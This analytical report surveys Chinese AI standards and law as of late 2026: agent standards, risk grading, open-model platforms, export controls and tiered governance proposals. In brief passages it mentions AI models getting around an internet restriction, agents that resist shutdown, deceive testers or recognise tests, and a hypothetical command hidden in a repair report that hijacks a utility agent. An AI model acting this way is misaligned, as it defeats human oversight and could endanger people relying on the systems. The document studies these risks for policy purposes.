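China has several standards for agents, in force or in preparation, that cover parts of the loss-of-control problem, such as permissions and emergency shutdown. The most important text, a mandatory standard for agents, is not due until the end of 2027. China has very little on open-weight models. No published Chinese standard sets a numerical limit on a model's dangerous abilities or on how far an agent may act by itself.

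### From the 2025 plan to the current list

TC260's January 2025 plan matched standards to the risks in version 1.0 of the Governance Framework. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), an annex linked the standards to three kinds of inherent risk (models and algorithms, data, and systems) and four kinds of application risk (networks, the physical world, cognition and ethics). The committee took comments on the plan from 26 January to 21 February. By then it had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three practical guides, and was working on one mandatory standard, six more recommended ones and another guide.

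The plan followed version 1.0, which had only one sentence on an AI takeover and did not cover the dangers of open weights. Drafters working through its list of risks had little reason to write a standard on either.

TC260 does not seem to have published a second edition. It has assigned Working Group 9, which covers AI security, to propose a new standards framework. The group first met during a week of TC260 sessions in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and Siemens. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has tested models for self-replication and deception, so the group can draw on people who know how to measure such behaviour.

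Its projects so far are more ordinary. The agenda published by SESEC (2026) includes government use of large models, AI companions, code-writing services, training text, the detection of AI-made content and the protection of minors, as well as agents and risk grading. Open weights and dangerous capabilities do not appear in any project title.

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out standards with little bearing on either danger.

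| Subject | Number | Date | Status | Danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services | GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | In force, recommended | Mainly harmful content |
| Labels on AI-made content | GB 45438-2025 | September 2025 | In force, mandatory | Misuse: unmarked fakes |
| Data for pre-training and fine-tuning | GB/T 45652-2025 | 2025 | Published, recommended | Unsafe training data |
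| Open-source licences | GB/T 44272-2024 | March 2025 | In force, recommended | Neither; legal confusion |
| Emergency response for generative AI | Practice guide | September 2025 | Published, voluntary | Harmful content, cyberattacks |
| Behaviour of agents | T/SIA065-2025 | October 2025 | In force, group standard | Unsafe actions by agents |
| Connections between agents | GB/Z 185-2026 | June 2026 | Published, guidance only | Agents nobody can identify |
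| Deployment and use of agents | Practice guide | July 2026 | Published, voluntary | Insecure agents |
| Agent applications | Plan 20263116-Q-252 | Due about December 2027 | Being drafted, mandatory | Agents exceeding their authority |
| Grading of AI applications | None yet | July 2026 | Draft, recommended | Risks of all kinds |
| Interaction between agents | Practice guide | July 2026 | Draft, voluntary | Impersonation, unauthorised access |
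| Data handled by agents | None yet | April 2026 | Proposed | Leaks, misuse of stored data |
| Open-source model platforms | None yet | 2026 | Draft under review | Depends on the final text |
| Limit on dangerous capability | None | None | No known project | Misuse |
| Tests of altered open-weight models before release | None | None | No known project | Misuse |
| Limit on resisting shutdown or deceiving testers | None | None | No known project | Loss of control |

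### How risk grading works

Grading decides which systems need the strictest treatment. Version 2.0 of the framework introduced three factors, and TC260 keeps them in version 3.0:

- The level of intelligence is how capable and autonomous the system is.
- The application is the setting in which people use it and what they use it for.
- The scale is how widely people use it.

The committee wants countermeasures to match the grade, but a system can rank high on one factor and low on another. A recipe chatbot with 50 million users ranks high on scale and low on application, while an agent that controls one chemical reactor does the reverse. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme in version 2.0 relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic.

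TC260 published a more detailed method on 15 July 2026, in a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. According to China Briefing, the developer or operator first classifies the application by its setting (such as finance or healthcare), its task, and its capability and autonomy. Tasks include generating content, supporting a person's decision and controlling something autonomously.

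The company then considers how likely each risk is and how severe the result would be. There are five grades: low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. If more than one grade could apply, the strictest applies.

Scale is no longer one of the three main headings. It presumably counts towards severity, because a fault usually does more harm when it affects more people.

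The draft is for a recommended standard, so a grade would not by itself oblige a company to do anything. China Briefing thinks regulators may later attach heavier filing, assessment or licensing duties to the upper grades, and that state-owned companies may ask for compliance with the standard in their tenders before any law requires it. TC260 is also extending its general guidance to particular industries. In July it invited organisations to help draft documents on AI in finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

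China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give 13 September 2027 as the last day for comments, but the year may be a mistake. That deadline would make the consultation unusually long, and 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication.

### Grading one agent

Suppose a city's water company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on company records and builds an agent that reads sensors, plans repairs and adjusts pipe pressure. The setting is a public utility, the task is autonomous control, and the agent can carry out long plans without help. The company and all the ratings below are invented.

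| Domain | What could go wrong | Probability | Severity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | A command hidden in a repair report makes the agent let an attacker into the control network | Moderate | High | Relatively serious |
| Information | The agent reveals customers' addresses and bills | Moderate | Limited | General |
| Physical world | The agent raises the pressure, bursts a main and cuts off a hospital | Low | Very high | Major |
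| Cognition and derivative risks | Engineers rely on the agent and forget how to run the network | Moderate | Limited | General |
| Ethics | The agent repairs pipes in richer districts first | Low | Limited | Low |

The strictest grade is "major", so the whole application is graded major. If the company had averaged the five grades, the agent's harmless record on ethics would have partly offset the danger to the hospital, and the result would have fallen between "general" and "relatively serious".

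But the result depends heavily on one estimate. If an engineer had rated the chance of a burst main "very low", the ratings for the physical risk and the whole application might have dropped to "relatively serious". The agent is new, so the company has no record of failures on which to base the estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a familiar type of pump breaks down, but they have much less evidence about a model that has just learned from their own data.

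The company must also decide whether to count its safeguards. A mechanical relief valve that opens when the pressure is too high would prevent the burst whatever the agent did, so it seems fair to count it. A written instruction to keep the pressure down is much weaker, because the agent might not follow it.

The task is also open to interpretation. If the agent only recommends a pressure and an engineer confirms it, the company can call this decision support instead of autonomous control. This is an improvement if the engineer checks the figures, but the agent is still effectively in control if the engineer confirms every recommendation within two seconds. China Briefing advises companies to design products around a target grade, which may lead them to build safer systems or just to describe the same system more favourably.

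The original developer's safety tests aren't enough to determine the grade either, because fine-tuning may have weakened the model's safeguards. So the water company would have to test its own version and grade it again after important changes.

A larger problem for open-weight models is that the draft grades applications, and weights alone are not an application. The same weights might be used in a homework helper graded "general" and a water system graded "major". A criminal who downloads them to attack the water system won't apply the grading method at all. The method can therefore help the water company decide how carefully to supervise its agent, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether to publish the model.

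### What the policy and standards on agents require

On 8 May 2026 CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy on agents, which Geopolitechs translated. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. An office agent might sort email by itself, for example, but need permission to write to a client and never be allowed to sign a contract. The user has a right to know what the agent decides alone, and the user keeps the final say. The policy does not specify which decisions belong in each group, so companies and industry regulators will have to work that out.

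The policy also sets different rules for agents depending on where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, CAC and the relevant regulator are to decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the ministries rely mainly on companies' self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. They support mandatory standards in fields including healthcare, transport, the media and public security.

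A recall makes sense for an agent that one company sells and operates. It is much harder if thousands of users have each built an agent on the same downloaded model. The regulator could order businesses in China to stop using the model, but it would first have to find them.

Geopolitechs observes that the ministries mention loss of control but do not centre the policy on catastrophe. It reports that many Chinese experts think stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. They believe people can still set firm limits on an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can shut it down. This is a reasonable argument for starting with practical controls, but it is less reassuring after July's break-in at Hugging Face, where the models got around a supposedly firm restriction on internet access.

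The mandatory standard for agent applications is the main attempt to make such controls legally binding. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划* (2026) approved the project on 27 June. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and CNCERT are drafting the standard, with CAC in charge. They have 18 months, the longest schedule of the 29 projects in the notice, which also covers products such as electric wheelchairs and sawing machines. The administration planned an English version at the same time.

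The proposed contents, which SESEC described in April, include rules on an agent's identity, its use of system permissions and tools, the data it collects, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs and monitoring, the blocking of abnormal behaviour, and emergency shutdown. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, whether the agent runs on a phone, a computer or a cloud server.

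Xinhua reported in July that the standard focuses on agents offered to the public. An agent used only by a bank's own staff, or a model still in the laboratory, would probably fall outside both the standard and the filing requirement.

The planned contents match most of the agent risks that TC260 describes in version 3.0. Identity, permissions and tools each have their own requirements. TC260's data security group has separately proposed that software check in real time what an agent writes to its long-term memory. People would have to verify some high-impact actions twice. Version 3.0 also warns of faulty reasoning and planning, in which an agent misunderstands its goal or takes a wrong route towards it. Of these risks, this is the closest to loss of control, but SESEC's list contains no requirement on it. Monitoring, human approval and shutdown can limit the damage from a bad plan, but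 they don't make bad plans less common.

TC260 added an appendix to version 3.0 of the Governance Framework with a nine-page risk management framework for agents. The drafters of the mandatory standard can borrow from the appendix, but it has no more legal force than the rest of the Governance Framework.

Some participants at the Zhuhai meeting objected to making the standard mandatory. They argued that nobody had clearly defined an "agent", that the technology was immature and that binding rules could hinder innovation. A vague definition causes confusion even in a recommended standard, and it is a more serious problem in a mandatory one because the definition determines who is breaking the law. If an agent is any program that can use a tool, an ordinary chatbot that searches the web may count. If the definition requires long, independent plans, a company can avoid the standard by adding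 a confirmation button.

In the meantime, companies have a growing set of softer documents:

- TC260 issued guidelines on deploying and using agents on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. They appear to have grown out of the draft in MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*, which covered open-source agent programs such as OpenClaw.
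- A draft guide on interaction between agents was open for comment from 29 July to 12 August, as Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* records. It covers identity checks, access control and secure communication, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).
- The GB/Z 185-2026 series consists of eight guidance documents on connecting agents. Ma Aiping, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports that they cover identity codes, how agents find each other and how they call tools. CESI led the work with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others.
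- An industry association published its own standard, China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), and put it into effect on the same day, 10 October 2025.

Several of these documents serve commerce as much as safety. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Ann Cao, 2026) describes the connection framework as a way to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. A November pact among CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and other organisations also combines the two aims. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists its eight measures, which include stronger security defences, compatibility between products and faster use of agents in industry.

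### Standards for open models

chinapolicy reports that a recommended national standard, GB/T 44272-2024, took effect in March 2025 and standardises how open-source licences are structured and how to tell whether two of them are compatible. If a company combines a program whose licence requires every modified version to stay open with another whose licence forbids publication, it can't obey both licences. A standard way of reading licences helps the company notice this before it sells the product.

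This is useful to a purchasing department, but it has little to do with misuse. At most, clearer licences might help honest companies notice a safety condition, such as the security review that Z.AI requires of very large firms that host GLM-5.3. Criminals will ignore the licence. The standard came from TC28, the national committee on information technology, not from TC260.

A draft on technical requirements for open-source model platforms could matter more, because most people get model weights from a few websites. Its drafters include CESI, Alibaba Cloud, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the OpenAtom Foundation, which is backed by MIIT and manages many Chinese open-source projects. Chinapolicy thinks the list of drafters shows which organisations Beijing trusts to define the field. OpenAtom's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, a former MIIT official, has argued for managing standards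 over their full life cycle, with stronger safeguards for product security, algorithmic ethics and data privacy.

To reduce misuse, the draft would have to tell platforms what to do with a dangerous model. For example, it could require them to check a developer's test results before hosting the weights and to look for known copies with the safeguards removed. CAC already expects hosts to remove problem models promptly, but a standard could define which models count as problems. Without a definition, a careless platform may believe it complies. Even a strict standard would not apply to foreign sites such as Hugging Face.

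GB/T 45652-2025, on data for training and fine-tuning, is relevant to companies that adapt open models honestly. The Shanghai laboratory found that small amounts of flawed data could make a model deceptive. But the standard cannot stop someone from fine-tuning a model to make it dangerous.

TC260's emergency response guide has a similar weakness. It is written for generative AI services, whose operators can take a system offline, so it is of little use against a modified copy of published weights on a private computer. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reports that TC260 released the guide on 22 September 2025 and that the risks it covers include AI-made misinformation and cyberattacks.

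### Does any of these set a measurable limit?

None of these standards so far sets a measurable limit, if that means a result that would require a company to hold back a model or stop using an agent. The licence standard has a different purpose. The guides offer advice, the grading draft relies on estimates of probability and severity, and the mandatory agent standard, as far as its contents are known, requires companies to put controls in place. China's recommended chatbot standard has numerical pass marks, but only for how acceptable answers are.

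The agent standard could still become more exact. Xinhua reports that the standard's drafters want to turn broad safety red lines into technical requirements that people can implement and test, as a legal basis for supervision and market access. Such requirements could test a control, such as whether an agent stops within ten seconds of an order. They could also limit behaviour or ability, such as how often an agent may exceed its permissions when nobody orders it to stop, or how many software flaws a model may exploit. SESEC's description fits tests of controls much better.

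China Mobile, which leads the drafting, is also working on ways to measure agent security. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 metrics in four groups to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body that writes technical standards for the internet. Its methods include attacking an agent to test its defenses. The metrics would give drafters a way to score agents, but someone would still have to decide which scores are unacceptable.

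### Why such limits are hard to write

A chatbot standard can tolerate some failures. If one answer in ten is unacceptable, the provider can filter it or apologise, and people can judge each answer separately. But nobody would accept an agent that ignored one shutdown order in ten, and rarer failures take far more testing to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent ignores fewer than one in 1,000 shutdown orders, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. The company may have to repeat the trials when it updates the model. Even 3,000 trials without a failure provide little evidence of how the agent would behave in situations the tester did not think of, or outside tests if it can detect when it is being tested.

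The result also depends on how the tester sets up the agent. In the Shanghai laboratory's malicious-code test, a safety reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate from 86 to 3 per cent. A standard with a 10 per cent limit would have passed the model with the reminder and failed it without. The drafters could make results comparable by requiring the same instructions, tools and time limit in every test. But companies would then prepare for that particular test, and their customers would use the agent in other ways.

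Dangerous abilities are hard to measure because testers have to find out the most a model can do. For open-weight models, that includes what the model can do after an attacker has trained it further. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that defences for AI are still at an exploratory stage and that testing AI is harder than testing in traditional cybersecurity. Sheehan and Singer also call the science of measuring AI risks immature, in China and elsewhere.

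Even if the testers agreed on a good measure, the committee would still need to choose the limit, and a fixed number soon goes out of date. Once criminals can freely download a model that scores 50 on a hacking test, banning the release of another that scores 45 achieves little. But if the committee raises the limit every time someone publishes a stronger model, it merely follows the developers. Researchers have proposed red lines based on the harm a model could do, which stay relevant longer, but testers then have to work out how a test score relates to a real-world attack.

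A strict limit would also work against Beijing's interests, because it would first affect the strongest Chinese open-weight models. These models bring the country influence abroad, and both defenders and attackers use them. Officials who want China to lead in open models have a reason to prefer rules about procedures, because a company can follow every procedure and still publish its models.

Setting requirements for controls would avoid much of this trouble. A standard could require a separate system to stop an agent within a set time, even when the agent is in the middle of a task and has permission to edit files. Inspectors could repeat the test without first agreeing on how intelligent the agent is. This rule would suit the company-operated public agents that the mandatory standard is supposed to cover. The equivalent for open-weight models would have to be a test before release, on a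 copy whose safeguards the testers had removed. No known Chinese standards project has taken this up.

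## When does Beijing use binding law instead of standards?

Beijing uses binding law mainly to control what AI services tell the public and which technology leaves the country. It addresses loss of control and dangerous abilities mostly through standards and guidance. Standards are therefore largely China's alternative to regulation for the most severe dangers, but not for AI as a whole. The role of law grew in October 2026, when the commerce ministry required companies to register certain AI exports and proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious code.

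### The AI law that has not arrived

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the draft and promised only legislative work on AI's "healthy development". The best-known text, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, is an unofficial draft. Cheung and Wang note that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote it independently, and that its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions".

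The NDRC promised in July and November 2026 to speed up legislation, which suggests that the government has taken up the idea again. But the NDRC is a planning agency and cannot pass a law. The State Council would normally submit a bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually considers a bill three times before voting. Until a bill appears, nobody can tell whether the law would restrict dangerous models or mostly promote the industry.

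Delaying a general AI law probably suits some officials. CAC needs the agreement of only a few ministries to replace a narrow measure on chatbots. A general law would force the leadership to decide which ministry is in charge of AI and how much development to give up for safety.

In October 2025, the Standing Committee added some language on AI risk to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, the new text covers risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, and endorses the use of AI to protect networks. The provision describes what the state will support and supervise. It contains no test that a model must pass, but it gives ministries a firmer legal basis for writing one later.

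Courts also put some pressure on AI companies. Under an Opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. A company that sells an agent therefore faces more legal risk from a careless design than one that sells a simple chatbot. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and someone harmed by an altered open-weight model would first have to find out who was running it.

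| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI language in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | No specific test or limit |
| CAC's filing rule | In force since August 2023 | Must pass an assessment before launching certain public services in China |
| Supreme People's Court Opinion | Issued | May owe damages if at fault |
| Registration before export | In force since 16 October 2026 | Must report certain transfers of AI technology |
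| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft | Would need a licence for some exports and could not make others |
| Comprehensive AI law | Promised | Unknown |
| Tiered rules for open weights | Proposed by scholars | Could not publish the most sensitive models |

### From private meetings to a public draft

In June and early July 2026 the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes discussions of limits on both closed and more open models, possibly only future ones. According to one source, officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund Chinese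 AI start-ups.

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry (MOST) publicly proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit 14 and restrict the other 26. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one, as MOFCOM explained when it last revised the catalogue in July 2025. The catalogue does not describe how officials decide whether to grant a licence, according to CSET's note on its translation of that revision, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (MOFCOM and MOST, 2025).

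The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibitions also cover core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

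For large-model technology more generally, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which is apparently enough: training that took 10²⁶ calculations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for performance, use or efficiency. The draft does not specify which rankings count. Its computing threshold matches the one in California's law on frontier AI and is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

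These tests can give different results for the same model. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers estimate training calculations by multiplying six by the number of parameters used per token and by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, calculations. That is about an eighth of the computing threshold, but the model would still qualify by size.

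Neither number measures how much harm a model could do to a hospital's network. A small model that is unusually good at hacking could fall below both, and officials would have to rely on the rankings or the separate entries for cyber tools. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is large enough to qualify, but the ministries would exclude technology that is already public.

### What counts as an export?

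According to the ministry's spokesman, the deciding question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. A foreign customer who types questions into a Chinese chatbot receives answers, while the model stays where it was. A customer who receives the weights gets the model itself. The spokesman's explanation leads to these results:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
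|---|---|
| Sells foreign customers access through an API, a website or an app | Not an export of model technology |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of model technology |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Publishes the technology of a restricted model as open source | Export, with an automatic licence available |
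| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export that appears to need an ordinary licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Transfers a prohibited technology abroad | Not allowed |

An automatic licence would give the ministry a record of the release but hardly any time to test the model, because the ministry expects companies that qualify to export almost as soon as they report.

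Some cases are still unclear. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that researchers at leading Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running a model on foreign-owned servers. The answer matters to developers that are short of chips at home and rent computing power abroad.

The draft is not yet law, but a temporary registration rule took effect on the day the ministries announced it. Companies must register before they sell ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must also register transfers that had already begun. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The rule lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

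DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported this on 22 October, citing Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registrations as state approval, which overstates the change. People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

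MiniMax's registration covers both open release and foreign licensing for some recent and forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian told companies they could continue commercialisation "as usual", as quoted in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Nothing suggests that the ministry first tested either company's models for dangerous abilities. MiniMax decided for itself what to restrict in the public version of M4.

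Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries do not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so companies have to register but the new licensing rules do not yet apply.

### Preventing abuse or keeping technology at home?

The ministry's first stated reason is safety. Its spokesman said attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that harm could follow if "non-state actors" obtained the technology. Xinhua's account of the explanation includes the aim of keeping AI under human control. The entry on malicious code fits these reasons well, because a government that wanted to keep attack tools from criminals would ban their export whether or not it led the world in making them.

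Much of the rest looks more like protection of a national asset. The draft covers advanced solar cells, where China has a commercial lead, although the ministry mentions their use in space and defence. A place in a global top ten shows how competitive a model is rather than how dangerous. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect a lead, but an outdated model may still help someone make a toxin.

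Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks Beijing prefers to keep research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. Earlier in 2026, the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

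The summer meetings also fit this explanation. They followed Washington's June order to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against Chinese interests. Keeping Chinese weights in China would stop rivals from benefiting from Chinese work, though it would not protect Chinese software from an American model.

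Letting companies give away weights with an automatic licence may still be compatible with Beijing keeping its technology, because people can use a model's weights without learning everything about how to build the next one. A company can publish the weights and keep its training data, methods and engineering experience. China then gains foreign users, and most of the knowledge that produced the model stays in the country.

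The automatic licence is harder to explain as a way of preventing abuse. A company that publishes its model's weights doesn't know who will use them or why, and it can't undo the release. If it instead installs the model on a foreign bank's servers, it knows the customer and can write conditions into the contract, yet the draft appears to subject that installation to closer review than publication.

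The proposed controls are also unclear about cyber tools. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside Z.AI's release of a model with strong hacking skills. The controls don't cover that model's weights because they are already public. If Z.AI's next model can write attacks on request, officials might treat it as prohibited malicious-code technology or as a general model that qualifies for an automatic licence. Their decision would depend on how the final catalogue defines an attack tool, since a good programming model is useful for both attack and defence.

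The present evidence suggests that the draft is meant more to keep technology and bargaining power in China than to prevent abuse, though the controls could still become a safety measure. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow, but is not doing so now. Export controls would also do little about abuse inside China, because a criminal in Shenzhen could still download a model from a Chinese website.

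### Tiered governance

Several Chinese legal scholars want rules that become stricter as an open model becomes more capable or sensitive. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented the clearest version at the Supreme People's Court round table in May 2026. The October draft is broadly similar but sets looser requirements for the strongest open models. This comparison is approximate because Chen and the ministries define their categories differently.

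| Type of technology | Chen's proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file it with a regulator | Most AI technology stays free to export |
| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and substantive export controls | Licence required, but automatic for open release |
| Core to national security | No open release in principle, or only within strict limits | Export prohibited for certain technologies |

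The middle row matters most for abuse. Chen proposed that officials assess a frontier model before its developer publishes it. Under the draft, the developer reports the release and can go ahead almost at once. Cheung and Wang had expected Beijing to move towards tiers, and noted that Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea to a general audience by late July. The draft partly confirms their expectation, but none of its AI provisions amounts to the security review Chen proposed.

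Huang Li proposes a stricter measure, a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise parts of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. A major national social science fund supported the research, which gives Huang's proposal some standing but no legal force.

Such a list has the advantage of addressing the danger directly. It would include a small model that was good at designing toxins, even if the model was far below every size threshold. A company could not avoid the list by arguing that its product was popular, useful to the Global South or open to inspection.

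But read literally, the list would bar almost every leading open-weight model. Any model that programs well can find some flaws in software, and developers use that ability to repair their own products. Most broadly trained models can also provide some chemistry knowledge that a weapon-maker could use. Huang's rule would need a measurable limit, such as a cap on how much more a model helps a beginner than a search engine does. No Chinese standard yet sets one, so such a law would depend on technical work that standards committees have not done.

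Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the drafting of the Model Law, which applies a related idea to AI in general. Developers would need a permit for systems on a negative list and would only register the rest. Zhang Linghan, who directs the Institute of AI Law at China University of Political Science and Law, also supports tiered rules. In a 2025 article, Zhang and He Jiaxin treated open source as a question of legal safeguards for responsible innovation. Both Zhou and Zhang would regulate by risk, but neither position requires a blanket ban on powerful open models.

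The tiers also leave open whose security counts. Chen's strictest category protects technology important to China's national security. A model that could help criminals attack hospitals abroad might pose little threat to the Chinese state and so fall into a lower tier. Huang's categories would cover that model because they concern what anyone could do with it.

### Making companies write their limits in advance

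Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose another way to use law without first agreeing on one national threshold. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make leading developers keep frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would trigger action, and what that action would be.

The proposal builds on China's emergency system. Under the Emergency Response Law, the authorities work in four phases: they prepare for emergencies, watch for early signs of them, respond when they occur, and rebuild afterwards. A national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's guide for generative AI services uses the same four phases and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

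A safety policy belongs in the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a building code that prevents fires, rather than to a fire escape. Before training, the company writes down its limits and planned protections. During development, it repeats the tests, and if a model crosses a limit, the company must apply the protections it promised.

This order especially suits open-weight models, because the later phases assume that someone can still contain the problem. A company might promise to withhold the weights if testers can remove the model's safeguards and then use it to complete a certain kind of attack. That promise is easier to make before the model exists. Once the company has paid for training and a rival is about to release a similar model, its managers have strong reasons to decide that a worrying result is not so serious.

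The main weakness is that a company could set its limits too high. If the law only requires a policy to exist, a developer can comply with one that would never stop a release. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting limits that no company may exceed, perhaps starting from the Shanghai red lines, or by having outsiders review each policy. They would also need the power to punish a company that broke its own policy.

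Zhang and colleagues note that California and New York have moved in this direction. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and New York passed a similar requirement in December 2025. California also gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Chinese regulators could borrow this approach without adopting any American threshold.

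### The American and European comparison

TC260's Governance Framework is voluntary, like the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But TC260 also drafts the standards that CAC relies on when companies file their services, so its advice can become part of a binding procedure more directly than NIST's can. American developers' clearest frontier safety duties come from state law, which does not depend on NIST's framework.

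The EU gives standards a more explicit legal role. A company that follows a harmonised standard under the AI Act is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. It may use another method but must then show that the method is good enough. For the most powerful general-purpose models, companies can meanwhile rely on a voluntary code of practice. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies that have not signed it must show equivalent compliance some other way.

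Like the European code, China's chatbot standard is a voluntary text backed by a binding duty. The larger difference is between the duties. The European code covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and developers must define levels of risk before they put a model on the market. At least one level must describe abilities that no current model has reached. China's filing duty depends on a service's influence over the public, not on its model's dangerous abilities.

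### Can standards do the work of law?

The best argument for standards is that nobody yet knows how to write a good law on dangerous AI. Legislators might choose a threshold that goes out of date within a year, and a statute is hard to amend. A standards committee can bring in the people who train and attack models, try out a test, and revise it when models learn to recognise it. Companies can gain experience with a method before they face penalties for getting it wrong. Flexible guidance also means a small firm doesn't have to follow a procedure designed for a company the size of Alibaba.

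Chinese ministries can issue binding rules quickly, so speed is a weaker reason to use standards than it first appears. CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and had binding measures in force four months later, while TC260's technical document on the same services took 21 months to become a national standard in force. The export registration rule applied on the day it was announced. Standards do move faster than China's AI law, which has been under discussion since 2023.

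A law can require a dangerous-capability test and leave engineers to write the method, so the need for technical expertise doesn't require standards to replace law. Companies on the standards committee would then have less influence, because they could argue about how to measure a danger but not about whether to test for it.

How much a binding law costs companies depends on its design. A broad law would burden start-ups that pose little danger, but one limited to the most capable models would affect few of them. Clear rules can also save companies money. The founder of an AI start-up that sells to businesses abroad told 财联社 that, before the export draft, companies had to judge the limits for themselves and often held back from foreign business to avoid risk. Binding rules also protect careful companies from less careful competitors, since a developer that delays its model for two weeks of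 testing can lose customers to one that does not.

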